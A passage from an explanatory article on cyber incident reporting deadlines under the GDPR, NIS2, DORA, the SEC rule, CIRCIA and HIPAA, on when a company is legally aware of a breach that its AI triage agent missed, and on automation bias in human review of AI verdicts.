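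The law firm White & Case (2026) expects a shared portal to have limited impact because one incident often triggers duties under several EU laws, some of which the portal would not cover. A company would also still have to decide separately whether an incident was "significant" under NIS2 and risky under the GDPR. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a single incident at a US utility can likewise require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

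The SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05. However, Pape (2026) reports in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that banking groups want the SEC to drop the rule, while asking Congress to keep a law on confidential threat-sharing. The two requests are consistent if the groups object to publicity, since the SEC's regime is the only one of the four that makes the report itself public, where the attacker can read it.

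### Rules written almost as an algorithm

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025, largely reduces the reporting decision to arithmetic. Firms must report "major" incidents to their supervisor. They must send the first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 sets out how to classify incidents.

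1. Check whether the incident affected critical services. These include systems that support critical or important functions and financial services that require authorisation. A successful, malicious and unauthorised entry into the firm's systems also meets this condition. If none of these applies, the incident is not major.
2. If it did affect critical services, check for malicious, unauthorised access that may result in data losses. If there was any, the incident is major.
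3. Otherwise, count how many of the six criteria below the incident meets. Two or more make it major.

| Criterion | Met if |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, are affected; or more than 30% of financial counterparts; or more than 10% of usual daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart the firm considers especially relevant |
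| Reputation | For example, the incident has drawn media attention or repeated complaints |
| Duration | The incident lasts over 24 hours, or a service supporting a critical function is down for over 2 hours |
| Geography | It has an impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data | A loss of data harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Costs and losses exceed or are likely to exceed €100,000 |

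Written as a formula, with *n* for the number of criteria met:

major = critical services affected AND (malicious access that may cause data loss OR *n* ≥ 2)

A programmer could code this test in an afternoon. Suppose a software fault takes a bank's payment app offline for 2 hours and 10 minutes. It affects 60,000 of the app's 900,000 clients, all in one country, and the bank expects it to cost €70,000. The affected clients are less than 7% of the total and number fewer than 100,000. If the incident meets no other criterion, only the duration counts, so *n* = 1 and the bank need not report. If refunds later push the expected cost to €105,000, *n* becomes 2 and the same fault is a major incident.

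Getting correct inputs for the code would take more work than writing the formula. The bank has to know how many clients tried to use the app and failed, though the regulation allows it to estimate from comparable periods when it can't find the actual number. Costs include staff time, compensation and lost revenue, which the finance department may not total for weeks. Somebody also has to judge which clients are especially relevant and whether an intruder's access "may" have led to a loss of data. An automated classifier that treats an empty field as zero would underreport, just as triage agents closed alerts when their searches returned nothing.

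Under DORA, a firm must treat incidents that are not major individually as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, occur at least twice in six months, and would be major when taken together. Software is well suited to this check, since a person who deals with a short outage in March may not remember a similar one from the previous October. But the check works only if someone has recorded both incidents and traced them to the same cause.

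### Tests that need judgement

Software can also apply several parts of the other laws. It can check whether a managed service was down for more than 30 minutes, calculate what share of its users lost access, and compare a recorded loss with €500,000. Once someone has entered a start time, it can count down to each deadline.

Legal criteria that require an estimate are harder to apply. Whether an incident was "capable of causing severe operational disruption" depends on what the intruder could have done, which means estimating which machines the stolen account could reach and what would have happened if those machines had stopped. A model with access to the network's design could help with this estimate, but it could also give a confident wrong answer if the network diagram is outdated.

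The harm a breach may do to people is harder still to put into numbers, but regulators have tried. In 2013 ENISA published a method for scoring the severity of personal data breaches, which some organisations still use. It has the formula

*SE* = *DPC* × *EI* + *CB*

where *SE* is severity. *DPC*, the data processing context, usually starts at 1 for simple data such as contact details and at 4 for sensitive data such as health records, and the assessor can adjust it. *EI* runs from 0.25 to 1 according to how easily someone could identify the people concerned. *CB* stands for the circumstances of the breach and adds, for example, 0.5 if the data has gone to unknown recipients and another 0.5 if someone acted maliciously. A score below 2 is low, 2 to 3 medium, 3 to 4 high, and 4 or more very high.

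Assessors need judgement only to choose the numbers, because the arithmetic is trivial. A list of names and email addresses is simple data, so *DPC* would normally be 1. If the list came from a clinic that treats addiction, a person's presence on it would reveal something about their health, and an assessor should choose a much higher number. With *EI* and *CB* both at 1, raising *DPC* from 1 to 4 increases the severity from 2 (medium) to 5 (very high). A model might detect the problem if given the source of the list, but a program that checked only the column headings would miss it.

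Materiality is hard to reduce to a formula. A common rule of thumb among accountants was that an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts is immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff accepted that figure as a starting point but warned against relying on it alone, because a small error can hide something investors care about, such as a failure to meet analysts' expectations. The SEC took the same view when it adopted the cybersecurity rule in 2023, telling companies to consider harm to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness as well as financial figures.

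Regulators have good reasons to use vague tests despite the trouble they cause. A fixed threshold encourages companies to stop counting just below it, and no list of numbers can anticipate every kind of harm. But someone outside the company can check a number. If a bank recorded 2 hours and 10 minutes of downtime, an auditor can check whether that entry was correct and whether the bank applied the rule. An auditor who reads "we concluded that risk to individuals was unlikely" has to repeat the whole judgement. If software wrote that sentence, the auditor also has to find out whether anyone made the judgement.

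### One theft under three laws

The company in the earlier example, which is listed in New York and runs IT services for European hospitals, lost customer and staff account records. Suppose the records contain names, work email addresses and job titles, and that an intruder copied them without interrupting any services.

Under the GDPR, the company is the controller of its own employees' records, so it must decide whether to notify an authority. It is probably a processor for the accounts of hospital staff, in which case it must tell the hospitals, and each hospital decides for itself whether to notify. ENISA's method gives a severity of 1 × 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is medium. Although this score isn't the legal test, it is hard to reconcile with a claim that risk is unlikely, since criminals could use the records to send convincing false emails, so the company should probably notify the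 authority.

The missing fact is whether the records were readable. If the company had encrypted them properly, the intruder had not obtained the key and the company still had its own copy, European data protection authorities would generally accept that the company had to document the breach but did not have to notify anyone. If the files also contained readable passwords, the case for notifying would be much stronger, and the company might also have to warn the employees. Under the Digital Omnibus proposal, the version with names, emails and job titles might no longer be reportable, because it would be difficult to describe medium severity as a likely high risk.

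Under NIS2, the company has to apply the Commission's more exact criteria because it is a managed service provider. If the stolen accounts are the ones hospital staff use to log in to its service, the incident is significant because a suspected malicious act has compromised data related to that service. This is true regardless of how many accounts were involved or whether the service kept running.

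The answer here depends on what the accounts were for. If the intruder had copied only the company's payroll records, the data would have little to do with the service, and this criterion would probably not apply. The company would then have to consider the other criteria, including whether the intruder's access was capable of causing severe operational disruption. An administrator account that could shut down hospital systems might meet that test even though the intruder never used it to do so.

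The word "suspected" also makes the legal test depend on triage. The test requires only a suspicion of malice, but someone has to form that suspicion. When the AI labelled the login harmless on day 1, it removed the suspicion that would have led the company to apply the criterion.

**The SEC rule.** Suppose the company has annual revenue of $2 billion and expects to spend $3 million on the investigation, legal advice and new security measures. This expense is 0.15% of revenue, the service never stopped, and the stolen data is not especially sensitive. Many companies would conclude that the theft was immaterial.

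Suppose also that one hospital group provides a fifth of the revenue, or $400 million a year, and that its contract allows it to leave after a security failure. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will, the expected loss is $100 million a year, more than thirty times the cost of the investigation. The law does not set a threshold for expected losses, so this figure doesn't settle whether the company must report the incident, but a reasonable investor would very probably want to know. The judgment depends mainly on the contract's terms and on how likely the person who manages that customer thinks it is to leave.

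The three missing facts would normally come from different departments. Engineers know whether the files were encrypted, the service team knows what the accounts give access to, and the sales or legal team knows the contract. A triage agent that searches security logs would find part of the first two at best. An organisation could connect a model to all these records, and has good reason to when the deadline is 24 hours. It would then have to trust the model to notice when a fact was missing and ask for it instead of making a plausible assumption.

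### What is known about language models on this task

Most of the evidence is about writing reports. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) cites a study, *Integrating large language models into security incident response* (Kramer and others, 2025), as showing that incident summaries written entirely by a language model often left out key details and introduced factual errors. Summaries that people helped to produce were more reliable.

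A summary that omits or invents a detail can change a lawyer's conclusion about whether an incident must be reported. If it omits that the files were encrypted, the lawyer may notify an authority needlessly, which takes time and may harm the organization's reputation. If it omits that the files contained passwords, the lawyer may decide not to notify. An engineer might see an invented detail in the summary and object to it, but nothing in the summary shows that a detail is missing.

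Phan and colleagues measured how often a language model makes unsupported claims in incident reports. They staged attacks on a test network alongside ordinary activity. An automated defence system watched the network, and the model turned the system's findings into short reports. The researchers split each report into individual claims and checked them against the system's evidence. When the model received the findings with little preparation, 32% of its claims had no support. Asking it to reason step by step before writing only reduced this to 25%.

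Their own method, DeepFaith, reduced unsupported claims to 8%. It sorts the evidence into labelled fields for the stage of the attack, the times, the events and the defensive action taken. It then tells the model to use only these fields, checks the result and has the model rewrite any report that scores too low. Without the check, 14% of claims lacked support, so the check helped, but organising the evidence beforehand mattered at least as much.

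The main test used Llama 2, which the US company Meta released in 2023. Current models would very likely invent less, so the 32% figure is best read as a warning about simply giving a model raw findings. The comparison between methods is more likely to hold, because DeepFaith produced 10–16% unsupported claims with four smaller models, all well below the rate for plain prompting with the larger one.

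DeepFaith accepts a report once at least 80% of its claims have support. In the paper's worked example, it accepts a report that scores 83%, which means about one claim in six lacks support. That might be acceptable in a draft for a colleague, but it should not be in a filing to a regulator. Timing errors are a particular concern because legal deadlines depend on dates. Even with DeepFaith, 11.2% of cases in an analysis of 200 reports had timing errors, such as events in the wrong order, compared with 25.8% for the plain model.

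Reports from a fixed template, which copies the system's findings into prepared sentences, contained few invented events (5.2%) but left out important evidence in 22.5% of cases. Organisations that rely on forms instead of language models therefore risk leaving out important evidence, because a form only has room for the information its fields cover.

More fundamentally, the researchers scored each report against the defence system's own evidence, so a report could repeat that system's triage mistakes without losing marks. If the system had missed the theft of a second database, a report that never mentioned the database could still have scored 100%.

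Neither study tested whether a model could decide if an incident was reportable. A model that summarises a breach accurately may still misjudge the risk to people, so the error rates for drafting can't be used to estimate the error rate for classification. DORA's criteria would be a good first test of classification because the inputs determine the correct answer. Researchers could also withhold one input at a time and see whether the model asks for it.

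Nobody has a ready supply of correct answers for materiality. Companies' Form 8-K filings show the incidents they decided to disclose, but the incidents they judged immaterial mostly leave no public trace. A number of companies also used Item 1.05 of the form for incidents they had not found to be material, and in May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to stop doing so. A model trained or tested on those early filings would learn, or be scored on, what cautious lawyers chose to publish. GDPR records could work better, since controllers must also document the facts of breaches they did not notify. Those records are private, so a data protection authority would probably have to assemble the test itself.

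## When an organisation is treated as knowing about an incident

Most reporting deadlines start when an organisation learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. In the example, the company's AI closed the alert about an administrator login on day 1, and an outside researcher reported the theft on day 24. If the company became aware on day 24, its 72 hours under the GDPR end on day 27. If it was already aware on day 1, the deadline passed on day 4, and the company was 20 days late by the time anyone there heard of the theft.

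The date an organisation is treated as knowing about an incident depends on whether an AI system's classification, or a record that no person has read, counts as the organisation's knowledge. No court appears to have decided this for AI triage. The wording of the reporting laws resolves part of this question, and older cases about corporate knowledge help with the rest.

### How the reporting laws define knowledge

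The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains what "aware" means in the GDPR in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first carry out a short investigation, during which it does not count as aware. If the researcher sent the company a sample of the stolen records, the company would be aware on day 24. If the researcher only described a suspicion, the company could check first, and the notification period would start a little later.

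The guidelines also limit how long a company can remain unaware. A controller must have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and it must act on any initial alert, by which the Board means a suspicion that an incident may involve personal data. If the controller is slow to act and there was a breach, the authority could treat the delay as a failure to notify. It is unclear whether an AI's investigation counts as acting on an alert. The company could produce a log of everything its agent looked up, but the authority could reply that the agent closed the alert after a search that returned nothing, and that nobody asked why.

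The preamble to Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 applies nearly the same test to managed service providers under NIS2. A provider is aware when, after an initial assessment, it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred.

The hospitals' own GDPR deadlines start later. The company handles their staff accounts as a processor, and the EDPB considers a controller aware once its processor has informed it. A 2017 draft of the guidance would have made the controller aware as soon as the processor was, but the final version dropped this. If the company tells the hospitals on day 25, their 72 hours begin that day, regardless of what the company's AI recorded on day 1.

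CIRCIA's reporting deadline will run from when a company reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*, CISA expects subject-matter experts, not executives, to do the analysis behind that belief, and expects it to take "hours, not days". A company therefore could not delay the deadline by keeping the news from its board. But an AI that replaces tier 1 analysts may remove the people who would have formed the belief.

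The SEC's deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, a decision it must make "without unreasonable delay". When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, its examples of unreasonable delay included changing the criteria for telling management about an incident in order to postpone disclosure. Retuning a triage agent for that purpose would therefore count as unreasonable delay, but retuning it to reduce false alarms probably would not, even if both changes hid the same incident.

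The US health privacy law HIPAA has the broadest definition. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or "by exercising reasonable diligence" would have known. It also treats the organisation as knowing whatever any workforce member or agent, other than the person who committed the breach, knew or would have known with such diligence.

The table applies these rules to the theft, assuming that the intruder copied the records on day 1. It also assumes that the company's customers include American hospitals whose patients' health information was in the files, because otherwise CIRCIA and HIPAA would not apply.

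| Law | Knowledge required | Likely start of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Reasonable degree of certainty | Day 24, or shortly afterwards if the researcher's claim needs checking |
| NIS2 | Reasonable degree of certainty, after an initial assessment | The same |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief | The same |
| SEC rule | A decision that the incident is material | The day of that decision, after day 24 |
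| HIPAA | Actual knowledge, or what reasonable diligence would have revealed | Day 1 if diligence would have revealed the theft, otherwise day 24 |

### How much certainty an AI's flag provides

If the AI had escalated the alert on day 1 but nobody had opened it, a regulator might argue that the company was aware of the incident from that day. The argument depends on how often the AI's flags are right.

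In the earlier SOC example, the AI catches 95% of three real incidents a day and also escalates 300 harmless alerts. The chance that any one flag is real is

2.85 / (2.85 + 300) ≈ 0.9%

A flag is a reason to investigate, but it falls far short of a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has occurred. If every flag counted as awareness, the company would face about 300 new reporting deadlines a day, nearly all for incidents that never happened.

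AIDA's flags were far more reliable in the October 2026 test, where 218 of the roughly 229 alerts it escalated (95%) came from the attack. But 18% of the alerts in that test were attack alerts. At the base rate of 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite, an agent with the same error rates would correctly escalate about one of every 10,000 alerts and wrongly escalate about 108, so again fewer than 1% of its flags would be real. A flag from the same software could therefore be near-conclusive evidence of an attack in one SOC and weak evidence in another.

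Whether an organisation is treated as knowing about an incident also depends on the content of the flag. A flag that an administrator logged in at an odd hour is weak evidence of an incident, but a flag that a named file of customer records went to an unknown server, with the transfer log attached, might convince the first analyst who read it. There are three main views on whether such a flag can make the company aware before anyone reads it.

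### The view that only people can know

The argument for counting only human knowledge has three premises.

1. Certainty and belief are states of mind.
2. People have states of mind and software does not.
3. A company therefore knows what the relevant people in it know, and nothing more.

On this view the deadline starts on day 24, whether the AI closed the alert or flagged it and nobody looked.

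US agency law offers some support for the view that an organisation learns of an incident when its staff do, not when its software detects it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so software would not be an "agent" whose knowledge HIPAA attributes to a hospital. This view also lets a company establish when it learned of an incident by asking its staff and reading their messages.

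In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when software made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and a fault led its system to trade with B2C2's software at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known of the mistake, but no one at B2C2 had been watching. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed when writing the software and up to the time of the trades. It found that the programmer had not known such a mistake would occur, so the contracts stood.

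This approach works for a fixed triage rule, because an engineer who writes a rule to close all alerts about night-time administrator logins knows which alerts it will close. It works badly for an agent built on a language model. The majority relied on the trading programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Nobody who wrote the triage agent's instructions could have listed its verdicts in advance, and the firm that trained the model did not know about this login. Looking for a programmer who knew would therefore again give day 24 as the date of knowledge.

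Jonathan Mance, a former British judge on the court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious. His test depends on what someone paying attention would have known rather than what anyone actually knew.

### The view that a company knows what its systems register

The second view starts from how companies work.

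1. A company has no mind of its own and must act through people, procedures and machines.
2. If it relies on a machine to notice and remember things, the machine does work that employees would otherwise do.
3. The law already attributes employees' knowledge to the company, so it should treat the machine's output in the same way.

Premise 3 draws on *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which also concerned unfiled reports. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. A jury convicted the bank on 31 counts of failing to report. The appeal court approved the trial judge's instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so the bank could know of the duty through one employee and of the withdrawals through another.

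In the example, a help-desk worker might have heard about a strange session on a hospital account while an engineer noticed an unusually large transfer. Neither fact alone suggests theft, but together they might. Other courts have been wary of combining knowledge in this way. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let the government prove a company's knowledge of false claims by combining innocent pieces of information held by different employees. The court in the bank case also combined only what people knew.

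In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes treating a company's algorithms as part of its mind. He draws on a thesis from philosophy that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists thought, such as a notebook that a forgetful person relies on. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he suggests holding a company liable for an algorithm as if it were an employee, if the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. A triage agent that a SOC configures and uses to save labour would probably meet both conditions.

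The deadline's start date depends on what counts as registering an incident. If the AI's verdict counts, a sufficiently reliable and specific flag might start the deadline on day 1, even if nobody read it. The actual verdict was "harmless", so the deadline would still start on day 24. Treating the agent as an employee gives the same date, because an analyst who looks at an alert and wrongly dismisses it does not know that a theft has occurred.

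If an organisation is treated as knowing whatever its stored records contain, the deadline starts on day 1, because the logs contained the login and the copying. But companies log so much that their deadlines would start before anyone could tell which events mattered. This would in effect abolish the requirement of awareness.

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, offers a more selective version in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025). Under her model, called systems intentionality, a company's state of mind shows in the systems it uses. The company is taken to know a system's critical features, including its automated parts, because the system could hardly work as designed otherwise. Default settings and missing steps count as choices. A company that claims a result was a mistake has to prove it, which becomes harder if the result keeps recurring and nobody corrects it.

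The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, considered these ideas in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offering courses funded by government loans had removed enrolment safeguards that reduced a known risk of signing up unsuitable students or people who did not realise they were enrolling. Justice Gordon reasoned that companies think and act through systems. Justice Edelman also accepted that a company can be held responsible for automated processes if the system was built with the authority of senior people. Cheong reads two more judges as supporting Gordon's reasoning, but Bant calls that conclusion arguable. The case concerned unfair business conduct, not reporting deadlines, and Bant acknowledges that much depends on how later courts interpret the decision.

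A SOC would resemble the college if it stopped rechecking closed alerts to save time, while knowing that its AI missed some attacks. Bant's model could support a finding that the company knew its process would leave real incidents unreported, but it would not show that the company knew about this particular theft on day 1. The model is therefore better suited to judging how blameworthy the company was than to determining when it became aware of an incident.

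### The view that a company knows what a properly run system would have registered

The third view relies on constructive knowledge, which means treating someone as knowing what they ought to have known.

1. The law requires a company to take reasonable steps to detect breaches.
2. A company should not benefit from failing to take those steps.
3. Its deadline should therefore start when a company that had taken them would have known.

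HIPAA uses this approach explicitly. In the example, the start of the deadline depends on why the AI closed the alert. If the company had never switched on the relevant log and a competent SOC would have done so, the deadline might start on day 1. If the AI was well tested and the login looked ordinary even to experts, reasonable diligence would not have revealed the theft, and the deadline would start on day 24.

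Cost can help to determine what was reasonable. For a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $100,000 a year more than the cheapest of the simpler designs, all of which missed far more attack alerts. A large company that chose the cheapest design after seeing such results would struggle to argue that its detection was diligent. In 2024, before such agents were widely available, the same choice would have been weak evidence of a lack of diligence.

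Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to turn this reasoning into a formula. Each search that a company could run to establish a fact gets a score:

*s* = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + *t*/*τ*)

Here *ε* is the search's total error rate, *t* is the time or other resources it takes, and *τ* is a reference value that suits the context. Suppose a check of login records takes 5 minutes and is wrong 10% of the time, and *τ* is one hour. The score is 0.9 / (1 + 5/60), or about 0.83. If the check took 30 days of continuous work, the score would be about 0.001. A company has constructive knowledge if the best search available to it scores above a threshold, and actual knowledge only if it ran a search that was reliable enough.

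The formula reflects the sensible idea that ignorance becomes harder to excuse as finding out becomes easier. But a court would have to choose *τ* and the threshold, and those choices could determine the result. The error rate has the same weakness as accuracy, since a system that closed every alert would score almost 1. For missed incidents, *ε* would have to reflect the share of real incidents that the search misses. Perrier tested the framework only in a toy simulation with 62 invented documents and four questions.

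Hindsight is another difficulty, because the login on day 1 looks suspicious after a theft but was one of 3,000 alerts that day. Published miss rates also vary so widely that a regulator has no settled standard for what a properly run AI would have caught.

Constructive knowledge also fits badly with short deadlines. HIPAA allows up to 60 days, although organisations must notify sooner if they reasonably can. If discovery counts from day 1, the final deadline is day 61, and a company that learns of the theft on day 24 still has 37 days. Under a 72-hour rule, the same company would have missed the deadline before it learned of the theft. This may be a good reason for the GDPR's approach, which ties the deadline to actual certainty but lets authorities treat a slow investigation as a failure to notify.

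The three views give these dates for the example:

| View | AI closes the alert on day 1 | AI flags it on day 1 and nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Only people's knowledge counts | Day 24 | Day 24 |
| The system's verdict counts | Day 24 | Day 1, if the flag is reliable and specific enough |
| Everything in the system's records counts | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| What a properly run system would have registered counts | Day 1 if a properly run system would have caught the theft, otherwise day 24 | Day 1, or soon after, if a prompt check would have confirmed the theft |

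### Why a company might prefer not to look

If only human knowledge counts, a company can avoid reporting duties by having fewer people look for incidents. Diamantis argues more generally, in a summary of his own work titled *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), that automation will increasingly protect companies from liability as long as the law equates corporate misconduct with employee misconduct.

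The incentive can be put in numbers. Let *R* be what a prompt report costs the company in embarrassment, legal fees and lost business. Let *q* be the chance that an outsider exposes an incident that the company did not look for, and *P* the extra penalty it then faces. A company that looks and finds the incident pays *R*. One that does not look pays *q*(*R* + *P*) on average. Looking is the cheaper choice only if

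*P* > *R*(1 − *q*) / *q*

If a report costs $1 million and outsiders expose 40% of such incidents, the penalty for late reporting must exceed $1.5 million to make prompt reporting cheaper than waiting. If they expose 10%, it must exceed $9 million. When a company is treated as knowing only what its staff know, it pays no penalty for lateness if it reports within 72 hours of the researcher's call, because that report is on time.

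This calculation leaves out the harm that an undetected intruder does to the company itself, for example by deploying ransomware. That harm gives the company a strong reason to look. The incentive not to look is more dangerous where outsiders bear most of the harm, as when an intruder quietly steals customers' records. It also affects small decisions, such as whether to pay people to recheck closed alerts, more than the decision to have a SOC at all.

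The main reply is that other rules already penalise a failure to look for incidents, so there is no need to broaden the meaning of knowledge. Under the GDPR, the ability to detect a breach in time is part of the security a company must provide. The EDPB notes that authorities can penalise inadequate security and a failure to notify as separate infringements. The reply is strong because a security rule addresses the actual fault, poor detection, and an authority can apply it even when no theft has occurred. The company also keeps a notification deadline that it can calculate and meet.

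However, not every reporting law comes with such a rule. The SEC requires listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks, but Item 1.05 does not set a minimum standard of detection. CIRCIA does not set general security standards either, though many of the organisations it covers must follow other rules. A security penalty, like a penalty for lateness, also usually depends on someone exposing the incident. If *q* is low, authorities will seldom learn that a company's detection was poor.

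The doctrine of wilful blindness covers some of the worst cases. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. Perrier gives the example of a company that filters out alerts from a reliable compliance model. Ordinary neglect in a SOC is harder to fit into the doctrine. Managers of the SOC in the earlier example can be almost certain that their AI misses some incidents, but any particular closed alert has only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being real. A manager who never orders a recheck would probably fall outside the doctrine, but one who tells an analyst not to reopen an alert that looks like theft could fall within it.

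## Why human review often fails to catch the AI's mistakes

A company that wants to catch its AI's mistakes usually asks a person to approve the AI's decisions. This works only if the reviewer disagrees when the AI is wrong, and reviewers often accept the wrong decision.

Psychologists distinguish two errors in how people use automated aids. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as taking a server offline because the AI mistook a nightly backup for data theft. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A missed report usually begins with an omission error. In the earlier example, the AI closed the alert about the administrator login on day 1 and nobody looked further. If an analyst had read the "harmless" verdict and agreed with it, that would strictly have been a commission error, but the result would have been the same because the AI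 was recommending that they do nothing.

### What the early experiments found

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment on these errors in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

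The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%). Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others, so the extra misses did not show in the total score.

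*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. This matters because students playing an unfamiliar game for course credit are a poor stand-in for security analysts. The review also found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, as they normally do in a security operations center.

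People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, even without automation. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having volunteers search artificial baggage-screening images for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later researchers found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, so professional experience does not remove it.

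### Analysts checking an AI's verdicts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment in which 167 professional security analysts each classified 25 emails as malicious or not. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious. One group of 56 analysts saw the verdict of Microsoft's triage agent and could read its short written rationale. A control group of 52 worked without AI.

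The agent had classified all the emails correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. For each analyst in the first group, he changed the verdict on one malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a rationale that fitted the email's content. He also planted one false "malicious" verdict. The analysts had read that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who judged wrongly, with AI | Analysts who judged wrongly, without AI |
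|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted mistake) | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |

The agent's wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack. The estimate is imprecise because each analyst saw only one such mistake, but the rough 95% confidence interval for the 29-point difference, 12 to 46 points, excludes a trivial effect. The wrong "malicious" verdict had no statistically significant effect. The analysts therefore questioned the agent's alarms but deferred to its reassurances, which is the worse pattern for incident reporting.

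Bono instead argues that a SOC should let the agent close the emails it judges "not malicious" and have its analysts review the rest, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. Microsoft's product already works this way. On the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, this arrangement let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

The case is weaker when the agent does make mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of malicious emails, as in Bono's pessimistic scenario. Analysts who review everything would catch 88% of the attacks that the agent flags and 54% of those that it misses:

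0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54% ≈ 81%

If the agent closes emails without review, the attacks that review would have caught are missed, and recall falls to about 70%. Analysts without AI caught about 82%, but after adjusting for their experience, Bono found no statistically significant difference between their recall and that of the no-review arrangement. For an agent that catches 95% of attacks, the same calculation gives a recall of 86% with review and 84% without. Reviewing closed emails is an imperfect safeguard that becomes less valuable as the agent improves, but in this trial it still caught about half of the attacks that would otherwise have gone unseen.

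A field study of a working SOC is consistent with this. The university team whose agent handled eight tickets in the earlier trial built a fuller version and offered it to other analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared the agent's draft report with the report the analyst filed on 108 tickets. Analysts used all or part of the draft on 98 of them.

Analysts overruled the agent fairly often, but almost always toward a benign verdict. In all seven outright conflicts, the agent called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign and raised only two to malicious. The study's totals also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts.

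All 38 may have been correct. Nobody independently checked the tickets, and the analysts chose which ones to give the agent. The analysts were experienced, and Banstola and colleagues take their edits as a sign that they did not trust the agent blindly. One analyst caught an internet address that the agent had invented by asking where it came from. But nobody in the study reopened something that the AI had called harmless, which is the event that matters most for reporting.

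In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The age of the model, GPT-4o, matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

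The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other doctors. Bono's result is easier to interpret because he had a control group. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a July 2026 study of 185 medical students, AI use improved accuracy for 65 students and reduced it for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so a high rating did not indicate whether the AI had helped.

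Not every study finds that people copy the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, the trial did not plant errors, so it does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

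### Why closed alerts are the hardest to review

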